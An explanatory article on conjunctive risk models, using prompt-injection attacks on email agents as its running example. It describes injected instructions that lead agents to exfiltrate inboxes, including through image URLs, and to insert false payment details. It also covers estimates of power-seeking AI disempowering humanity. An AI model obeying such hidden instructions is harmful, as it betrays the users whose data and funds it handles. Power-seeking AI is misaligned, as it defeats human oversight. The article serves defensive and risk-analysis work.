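# Conjunctive Risk Models: When Removing One Necessary Condition Removes the Danger

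## What it means to model a danger as conditions that must all hold

A conjunctive risk model describes a disaster as the joint result of several conditions, all of which must hold for it to happen. Security engineers use such models for computer break-ins, and AI safety researchers use them for dangers that range from stolen email to the loss of human control over advanced AI. Much of their appeal is that removing any one condition seems enough to prevent the disaster.

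Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security guideline for developers, describes an imaginary AI agent (a language model that uses tools to act) called Email-Bot. Email-Bot summarises a user's new mail, looks things up in the old mail and sends replies. A stranger sends the user a spam email that tells the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the unread mail, Email-Bot reads the spam too, and if it follows the instruction, the stranger receives the contents of the inbox.

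For this to work, Email-Bot must read text that the stranger wrote, have access to private mail, and be able to send messages out. If it reads only mail from people the user trusts, the instruction never reaches it. If it runs in a test environment with no private mail, it may well obey the instruction, but there is nothing to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, it can obey and collect all the private mail, but it can't send it to the stranger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the combination its usual name and advised users to avoid it entirely.

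The stranger's trick is a prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks it to score a CV that contains a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate, nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's request as an order and the hidden line as material to read.

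Such attacks exist outside guidelines. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider extract confidential data by sending a single email, without the user clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May and knew of no case of anyone exploiting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a later campaign by real attackers, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which the same email carried a malicious attachment for the human and hidden instructions for the human's AI assistant. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign, so the report is evidence that strangers' instructions reach real inboxes, but not of how often they do.

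### Conditions, paths and what a defender can do to them

A *condition* is something that must hold for a given path to harm to succeed, such as Email-Bot's ability to write to strangers. A *path* is a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm, but would not if any one were removed. Besides the three conditions above, Email-Bot's path has a fourth, that the model obeys the injected instruction. Meta assumes this condition holds until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The usual list of three therefore includes only the conditions a designer can switch off.

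The necessary conditions depend on the particular harm as well as the particular path to it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email led the company's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Such an attack could do damage without leaking any secrets. In one of Barracuda's examples, the attack works even if the assistant has no access to private files and can't send messages. Hidden text in an invoice email instructs the assistant to add a false "priority action" to its summary, changing a supplier's payment details, and the employee who reads the summary then wires the money.

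In a *conjunctive model*, the harm happens only if every listed condition holds, as in the data theft from Email-Bot. In a *disjunctive model*, any one of several conditions or paths is enough. For example, a criminal who wants to profit from a company's email assistant can either steal data or redirect a payment. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short EA Forum reference entry, points out that both forms are simplifications. Real disasters often have a mixed structure, such as "A and B, or else C". Here A is necessary only for the first path, so removing it leaves the second path open.

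*Removing* a condition makes it impossible by design, so that no input or persistence restores it. Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, do this by ensuring that the database can never interpret a visitor's input as a command. *Weakening* a condition makes it less likely or harder to meet, but still possible. Training a model to ignore injected instructions so far only weakens the condition that the model obeys them, though the results can be very good. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic ran against its model Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported, but on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. OpenAI expects that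 prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and David C thinks that reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks may be the best available option.

The same safeguard can remove a condition or only weaken it, depending on its details. Meta allows a designer to satisfy the third requirement by having a person approve each outgoing draft. This weakens the condition, because users sometimes click through warnings without reading them, as Meta mentions. A fixed list of permitted recipients, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, comes much closer to removing the condition.

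An attacker can respond to a block in two ways. *Bypass* means meeting the blocked condition another way. An assistant that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from the web, and the image's address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. Willison calls the number of such exits "almost limitless". *Substitution* means switching to a different path, tool, model or target, as when a thief who cannot copy emails out of an inbox sends a doctored invoice instead. The two need different fixes. In a bypass, the defender correctly identified a condition the attack needed but did not fully remove it. In a substitution, the block may be working perfectly, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker had only one way to do harm.

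### The kill chain

The best-known version of "break one link" comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. All three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, where well-funded groups targeted the networks repeatedly over years. They took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging an enemy, then assessing the effect. The doctrine calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The paper applies the term to the steps of an intruder's attack, which the defender tries to interrupt.

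Their version has seven stages. The intruder researches and selects targets (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file such as a PDF (weaponization), and gets it to the victim by email, website or USB stick (delivery). The code then runs, usually through a software flaw (exploitation), and installs a backdoor on the machine (installation). The backdoor contacts a server that the intruder controls (command and control). Only then can the intruder pursue their goal, typically copying data out (actions on objectives). In this model, the paper states, "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", and it concludes that attackers, contrary to conventional wisdom, have no inherent advantage over defenders.

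The CyberWire describes a "seismic shift" in thinking about cyber defence after the paper came out. Lockheed Martin's current summary, *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, still presents the stages as steps an adversary must complete.

The claim is true by definition for a single intrusion that has to pass through all seven stages, as it would be for any list of necessary steps. It is less obvious why one mitigation should thwart an adversary who can try again. For that case, Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building new ones for every attempt is expensive, and that defenders can recognise the reused pieces.

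They support this with three attempted intrusions at Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a known flaw Adobe had not yet patched. A second email came the next day from the same address, with a different subject but the same exploit and installer. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients, a PowerPoint file of celebrities without makeup, and an exploit for a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders had sent it through the same intermediate internet address as the second email, disguised the contents with the same encryption method, and packed the same backdoor inside. Those overlaps were enough for the analysts to catch it at delivery, seven weeks before Microsoft released a patch.

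This case is good evidence that an attacker can replace the most impressive part of an attack and still fail because of the parts left unchanged. It is much weaker evidence that one mitigation is enough, because it covers only three attempts by one adversary, as told by the company that stopped them. An attempt that shared nothing with the earlier ones would have given the analysts nothing to match. The paper is fairly open about these limits. It warns that a defender who looks only at what happens after a compromise will lose to an intruder who uses a different backdoor and installer. The defender's advantage lasts only while countermeasures appear faster than the adversary adapts. The paper therefore advises building defences at every stage, which is a little at odds with the claim that only one mitigation is needed.

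Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) have since applied the scheme to attacks on AI agents in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Their version also has seven stages, beginning with prompt injection and then jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training. They do not treat the stages as strictly necessary, because attackers may skip some, merge others or carry out several at once. For example, an attacker needs no jailbreak if the injected instruction asks for something the model would do anyway under benign conditions. Email-Bot would presumably forward an email without a jailbreak, so even perfect protection against jailbreaks might not make it any safer. A defender who wants to stop an attack by blocking one stage has to show that the attack cannot succeed without it, even if most attacks include that stage. Brodt and colleagues call for defences across all seven stages.

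### Three uses of the argument in AI

Agent security concerns outsiders who take over an agent that its user trusts, as in the Email-Bot case. The conjunctive argument is that a designer can stop the theft by withholding one capability it requires, however cleverly the attacker words the email.

A person who misuses an AI model to help with an attack needs intent, skill, materials and a model that cooperates. Developers mostly work on the last condition. Anthropic, for example, measured how often its model Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests.

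In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the people who are supposed to direct it. This would take both a tendency to do so and the ability to get away with it, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 considers the model's alignment properties together with its covert capabilities. People disagree about how conjunctive such a disaster is. Joseph Carlsmith models it as six conditions that must all be true, while Nate Soares, as the EA Forum entry notes, models it as several conditions, any one of which could be enough.

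### Estimating a danger and defending against it

People use these models for two purposes, one of which is to estimate how likely a disaster is. In a conjunctive model, the disaster can be no more probable than its least probable condition. If one condition has a one-in-ten chance of holding, the disaster has at most a one-in-ten chance, however likely the other conditions are. In a disjunctive model, where any one of several conditions could cause the disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The choice of model therefore pushes the estimate down or up before anyone has assigned probabilities to the conditions.

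The other use is to choose where to defend, which may not require probabilities. An Email-Bot that has no way of communicating outward cannot send the inbox to a stranger, however many spam emails contain injections. The defender does have to be right that the theft requires outward communication and that the bot has no way left to do it.

A model can estimate a danger well but poorly predict the effect of removing one of its conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten thefts from a company's assistant begin with an email and the tenth begins with a shared document. A model that includes only the email path underestimates thefts by a tenth, which is a far smaller error than most risk estimates have. But the nine-in-ten figure describes what attackers do while email is open to them. If the company closes that path, some may switch to shared documents, so thefts may fall by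 less than nine tenths.

For the removal of one condition to be enough, Email-Bot's designer would have to close every outgoing channel, including image requests and clickable links as well as the tool that sends mail. The designer would also have to know whether the stranger wants this particular inbox or would be equally satisfied with a redirected payment.

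## When removing one condition blocks every path

Whether removing one condition is enough depends on how the conditions combine. Safety engineers draw this as a fault tree, a diagram with one unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching below. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that two kinds of gate connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. A purely conjunctive model has only AND gates, and a purely disjunctive model has only OR gates.

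Attack trees use the same gates to show how someone could cause harm on purpose. *Attack trees* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a thief who wants a document. The thief can bribe or blackmail an employee, or burgle the building. A burglary requires unlocking the door, deactivating the alarm, passing through the door and taking the document. To unlock the door, the thief can use a stolen key or force the lock.

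To list the paths, an analyst starts at the top and replaces each event with the events below it. At an OR gate, the list splits into one entry per option. At an AND gate, all the events stay together in one entry. Once only basic actions remain, the analyst deletes any entry that contains the whole of another entry, because its extra actions are unnecessary. The thief turns out to have four paths:

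- bribe an employee
- blackmail an employee
- use a stolen key, deactivate the alarm, pass through the door, take the document
- force the lock, deactivate the alarm, pass through the door, take the document

Pinchinat and colleagues count six attacks because the thief might deactivate the alarm before or after going through the door. The order doesn't affect which conditions are necessary.

A blocking set must include at least one condition from each path. Here the owner of the document must rule out bribery, rule out blackmail, and do something that stops both burglaries, such as fitting an alarm that no intruder can deactivate. No set of fewer than three conditions is enough. The alarm alone prevents burglary, but the thief can still pay an employee for the document.

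Removing one condition prevents the harm only if every path to the harm requires that condition, because any path that doesn't require it stays open. For the removal to be enough, the list of paths must also be complete, and the removal must not open a new one.

The fault tree literature uses confusing names for these ideas. Engineers call a path a "minimal cut set", and they call a blocking set with no unnecessary conditions a "minimal path set". *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for American nuclear regulators, illustrates both terms with a reactor that gets its water from two pumps through one valve. The water stops if the valve sticks closed or if both pumps fail, so those are the two cut sets. Water flows if the valve stays open and at least one pump runs, so the path sets are the valve with pump 1 and the valve with pump 2. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook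 with Aerospace Applications* (2002) suggests "minimal failure set" and "minimal prevention sets" as more descriptive names, but *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, still uses the old ones.

### Why finding the cause is not enough

Removing the cause that investigators find for one accident won't necessarily prevent the next. The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained why in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler.

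Mackie calls the short circuit an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the fire. The fire happens if and only if (A and X) or Y. A is the short circuit and X is everything else that had to accompany it, so together they make up one path to the fire. Y covers every other way the house could have caught fire.

Removing A blocks every path only if every path in Y also includes A, or if there are no other paths. Mackie's example of a necessary cause is the yellow fever virus. The virus alone is not sufficient for the disease, because some people are immune, but every way of getting yellow fever includes the virus.

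Experts can establish that the short circuit caused this fire without knowing everything in X or Y. They need to show that the short circuit occurred, that whatever else it required was present, and that no other sufficient set of conditions was present that day. Mackie calls such causal statements "gappy". Likewise, investigators of a data leak can establish beyond doubt which exit the data used without learning whether the other exits would have worked.

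Another of Mackie's cases is closer to what defenders face. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent someone else. Their actions caused the crime, yet arresting them beforehand would not have prevented it. Mackie points out that their absence would itself have combined with other conditions already in place to produce the same result. Blocking one path here triggers the other, whereas in the oil stove case the second path merely happens to exist.

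### An assistant with three exits

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for Email-Bot. Suppose that private data is present, a hostile email has arrived, and the bot has a 0.3 chance of obeying it. Stolen text can then leave through a web request (0.5 chance of working), an outgoing email (0.4), or the address of an image (0.2). These three paths differ only in the exit.

If the designer removes either the private data or the hostile input, the risk falls to zero, because every path requires both. If the designer removes web requests instead, how much the risk falls depends on the attacker.

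An attacker who knows only about web requests has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of success before that exit is removed and no chance afterwards. An attacker who picks the best available exit also starts at 0.15, but switches to email after the removal and has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance, so the removal cuts the risk by only 20%.

A more thorough attacker writes instructions that try every exit. If the exits fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the chance that at least one works is 0.76. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a risk of 0.228. Without web requests, the same calculation gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.156, which is about 32% lower.

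| What the designer does | Attacker knows only web requests | Attacker picks the best exit | Attacker tries every exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.228 |
| Removes web requests | 0 | 0.12 | 0.156 |
| Removes web requests and email | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Halves the chance that the bot obeys | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| Removes all three exits, the private data or the hostile input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

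Halving the chance that the bot obeys reduces the risk more than removing web requests altogether, unless web requests are the only exit the attacker knows. This is because every path requires the bot to obey, but only one uses web requests. These figures are for a single email, though, and an attacker who can send hundreds would probably succeed in either case.

The example also shows a difficulty in borrowing methods from engineering. NASA describes ranking basic events by how much preventing each one would lower the probability of the top event. By that measure, the importance of web requests is 0.15, 0.03 or 0.072, depending on the attacker. NASA also reports that often only 10% to 20% of basic events contribute significantly, which is a good reason to spend money on those few when the danger is a faulty valve. Repairing one valve does not make the others fail more often, but an attacker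 may respond to a blocked exit by switching to another, which would make the ranking out of date.

### Finding the smallest blocking set

With three exits, a designer can find the blocking sets by hand. Computer networks have far more paths, and researchers map them with attack graphs. Each point in the graph is a state of the network, and each arrow is a step by the intruder. Jha, Sheyner and Wing generated such graphs automatically in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). In their small example, an intruder wants full control of a machine that runs a database and can take four kinds of step.

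The most powerful of the four steps exploits a flaw in a remote-login service and gives an outsider full control of a machine at once. A defender who fixed only this flaw because it was the worst would not keep the intruder out of the database machine, although the intruder could no longer succeed without setting off an alarm. The other three steps are planting a file that makes a machine trust outsiders, logging in using that trust, and exploiting a local flaw to gain full control. Each of these three is on every path, so removing any one of them stops the attack.

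To check whether a proposed set of removals works, a computer deletes the corresponding arrows and looks for any remaining route to the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Jha and colleagues had already shown that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In this paper they show that it is equivalent to the "minimum hitting set" problem, which is to find the smallest group of items that includes at least one from each set in a collection.

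A reasonable shortcut is to remove the step that appears on the most paths, then the step that appears on the most remaining paths, and so on until no paths are left. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) uses the same method for a different engineering problem and gives its guarantee. With q paths to block, the shortcut removes at most 1 + ln q times as many steps as the minimum, and no fast method can guarantee a better factor. For 100 paths the factor is about 5.6, so if three removals would be enough, the shortcut might remove as many as 16 steps.

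The graphs also grow quickly. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four kinds of step and some further details to their example, the graph reached 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. But a graph with many paths can still have a small blocking set. An attack with twenty stages and two ways through each stage has more than a million paths, and a defender can block them all by closing both ways through any one stage.

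Later research has found similar difficulties. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) proves that it is computationally hard to choose which connections to block in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes such problems as often intractable.

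The calculation is harder still when attackers adapt. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who can fail against one pair of controls, try another pair, and return to the first later. Even if each control allows at most two attempts, calculating exactly how well the best such attacker can do is weakly NP-hard, which means it is hard at least when the numbers involved have many digits.

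These results all concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular network is too hard to analyze. For an AI agent with a handful of known conditions, the computation is trivial, and the designer's main difficulty is knowing whether the list of paths is complete.

### Paths missing from the list

A classroom exercise described by Vesely and colleagues shows how an incomplete list can mislead. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch then opens, which makes a relay cut the pump's power, and a timer serves as a backup. If the pump keeps running, the tank bursts. The full fault tree has five paths to a burst. The relay sticking closed is enough by itself to cause a burst and accounts for 86% of the probability. A fault in the tank itself accounts for nearly all the rest. The other three paths, in which the pressure switch fails together with some other part, add up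 to less than 0.1%.

The students' most common mistake was to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, which left out the relay's path. On such a diagram, every path except the fault in the tank itself goes through the pressure switch. A student could reasonably conclude that a perfect switch would remove almost all of the risk, when it would leave more than 99.9% of it. The student's logic would be correct, and nothing on the diagram would show that a path was missing.

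People often miss such gaps. In *Fault trees*, a 1978 paper on how people judge these diagrams, participants were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. They also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two. A designer who divides "the data leaves by email" into several detailed entries may therefore worry more about email without being any more likely to notice that images are missing.

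Software can help by comparing the list with a formal model of the system. Pinchinat and colleagues propose this as a way to find missing attacks. In their example, someone whose own burglar alarm switches off from outside may forget that other alarms let a person enter first and then switch them off within a short time. A model of the actual building would reveal the omission. However, the check takes a lot of computation, and the model may be too coarse. The attack graphs of Jha and colleagues have the same limit. They provably contain every attack possible in the model, but they cannot include a flaw that nobody put into the model. So a proof that a list of attacks is complete does not show that the model it relies on is complete.

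Defining categories so that nothing can fall outside them guarantees completeness. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for events in which AI contributes to the death of all or almost all humans. Either nobody intended to kill, or a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system did. Every such event belongs to at least one of these five categories, and they call it tautological that human survival requires preventing all five. Ensuring that no AI system ever intends to kill people would leave the other four possible. In their unintentional scenario, for instance, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve.

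The categories cover every case by identifying who intended the deaths, if anyone did, but each contains an unknown number of paths. Nobody can remove "unintentional omnicide" the way a designer can remove web requests from an assistant. Critch and Tsimerman say that each category warrants different preventive measures, but leave those measures outside the scope of their paper.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes sequences of steps. In one sequence, an AI-related hazard has large effects, spreads, defeats attempts to intervene, and ends in a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. In another, people gradually hand over authority to AI systems, without any sudden disaster, until they have no realistic way to take it back. An excellent emergency response might interrupt the catastrophe but do nothing about the gradual handover.

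Their conclusion matches the logic of fault trees. Blocking an essential step can lower the risk from that pathway, but a claim about overall risk also requires examining alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. They also warn against treating properties such as autonomy and access to tools as a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy. Their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, so it does not estimate how much risk would remain after blocking any particular step.

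A defender can sometimes block every path without having a complete list of them. Suppose Email-Bot has a fourth exit that nobody has noticed. Removing the three known exits would leave the data exposed, but removing the private data would still prevent theft, because there would be nothing to steal. However, removing the private data would not prevent false payment details from appearing in a summary, and an email assistant with no access to private email is not much use.

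## Multiplying probabilities along a chain

To estimate how likely a disaster is, people often list its conditions, give each one a probability, and multiply. The chain rule of probability gives the correct way to do this. For three conditions A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a spam email tells Email-Bot to search the inbox for passwords and then send them to a stranger. The bot obeys each kind of instruction 30% of the time. But if it has obeyed the first, it has probably failed to recognise the email as an attack, and it might obey the second 90% of the time. The chance of theft is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, rather than the 9% given by multiplying 0.3 by 0.3.

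The rule is exact for any number of conditions, so a wrong answer must come from a wrong probability or from a list of conditions that doesn't fit the danger. Small errors in the probabilities compound. Six steps at 0.8 each give 0.26, while six at 0.9 give 0.53. Someone who sets every step 0.1 too low can therefore get about half the right answer, even if each probability looks reasonable.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

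Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

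Other people have since given their own numbers for the same premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment put them to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

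| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (May 2023) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 90% |
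| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 69% |

The superforecasters' first three probabilities multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's, but their last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. They apparently think dangerous systems are more likely than he does, but also expect people to contain the damage. Part of the gap comes from the final premise, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question and therefore a poor one to leave to forecasters.

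When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. They could have set the individual estimates too low, but using medians could also cause the gap. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. The two results differ even though everyone multiplied correctly.

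When asked a differently worded question, the superforecasters put a 40% chance on artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance on an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplying these gives about a 2.4% chance of both, over a much longer period.

Carlsmith's own estimate is no more stable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but small increases could double the product, such as raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%.

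He also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He originally added only a percentage point or two for such cases. If that is right, reliably preventing any one of the first five conditions would remove most of the risk he was estimating, though it would remove less if the other routes are more probable than he thought.

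### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thinks the method itself pushes the answer down. His MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which describes three mistakes people make when they multiply probabilities to reach a small number.

People who multiply probabilities along a chain often fail to condition each one properly on the earlier steps. Even those who know the chain rule find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the first few unlikely steps really happened. They also avoid probabilities close to 100% because these look overconfident, so anyone can make an event seem improbable by dividing it into more steps. Twenty steps at 95% each give a total probability of only 36%. Finally, they overlook other routes to the same outcome and treat optional steps as necessary.

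Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that probably help in the last two.

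The example is memorable because Trump won, but it is weak evidence that the method generally gives probabilities that are too low. Someone who used Silver's method on every long-shot candidate would have been right about most of them. Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had gone badly.

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith's report. If people give every step about 50% to seem reasonably uncertain, the result is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The report also has a three-step version of the argument, and both versions give about 5%, which lies between those two figures. Soares worries that the 5% mostly reflects the method.

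Soares then tested the effect on himself. His quick answers to the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six steps would give a lower figure, and he got 69%. So the number of steps seems to matter, even for someone watching for the problem. But the extra steps lowered his figure by only eight percentage points, while his six-step figure differs from Carlsmith's by more than sixty.

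Most of that gap must come from what they believe about AI. Soares doubts that an AI system would often be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he expects few useful warnings. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, citing the response to the coronavirus. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but considers such an event very unlikely.

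### Is multiplying the mistake?

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death are one day revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

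Kaufman accepts part of the criticism. The first version of his model had so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for unlisted reasons came to 75%, which he later corrected. He also agrees that fully imagining a series of surprises is very hard, so people should take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks the method is good in general, because it makes people think through the steps. As evidence, he says businesses use it to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better there than guessing the total.

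That comparison shows that multiplying is sound when the numbers are good, but it gives Kaufman only limited support. A business can measure how many people get through each step and correct its numbers the next month. Nobody can do that for the loss of human control over AI, so a biased guess can go uncorrected for decades.

Carlsmith answers that arguments differ in how conjunctive they are, and that a good breakdown should reflect this. His example of a truly conjunctive prediction is that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Listing the steps separately is the right way to see how unlikely this is. But if one underlying fact would make several steps succeed together, he thinks that fact should be its own premise. He adds in his report that using very few premises is also risky, since it can hide how many things need to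 happen.

The same error can also make a danger look too probable, because reluctance to use extreme numbers makes people avoid probabilities close to zero. Suppose someone lists six routes to disaster and gives each a 20% chance, assuming that the earlier ones don't occur. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, and adding more routes raises it further. Soares makes this point about survival. If people survive whenever any of six premises is false, and each has an even chance of being false, the calculated chance of survival is 63 in 64.

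Soares therefore wants people to try a conjunctive argument for survival as well. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might not need all three. For instance, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a less competent research community might solve an easy problem. The multiplication is correct in both their arguments, so each depends on whether its conditions are necessary.

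### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

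The paper compares this to four coin tosses in which a single head saves everyone. If each way of surviving has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That probability rises to 66% if each has only a 10% chance, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore greatly change the total. Someone who gives each a 5% to 25% chance should get a probability of destruction between about 32% and 81%. The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which looks like an error.

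Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. They consider that a strong claim, given the difficulties with each. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they look thousands of years ahead and count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction.

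Carlsmith's estimate is too low if he has missed a route to catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' estimate is too high if they have missed a way to survive. Leonard Dung, one of their critics, suggested one such way, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones keep the others in check. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. But they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive.

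Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers depend on each other too much for the simple 50% figures to hold. People would probably use AI to oversee very powerful AI, but if alignment has failed, they can't trust the overseeing AI, so this kind of oversight fails too. Grossi assumes that half of oversight methods rely on aligned AI, which cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25% and raises the probability of destruction from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Treating bans on research as a third kind of oversight raises the probability of destruction to 10.4%.

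The formula already allows for this, since each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, and Grossi agrees that the equation stays the same. So the criticism is that 50% is a poor guess for the last layer. But Grossi's replacement estimates are not much better supported, because they come from dividing oversight into two or three kinds and treating the kinds as equally likely, and a different division would give a different answer.

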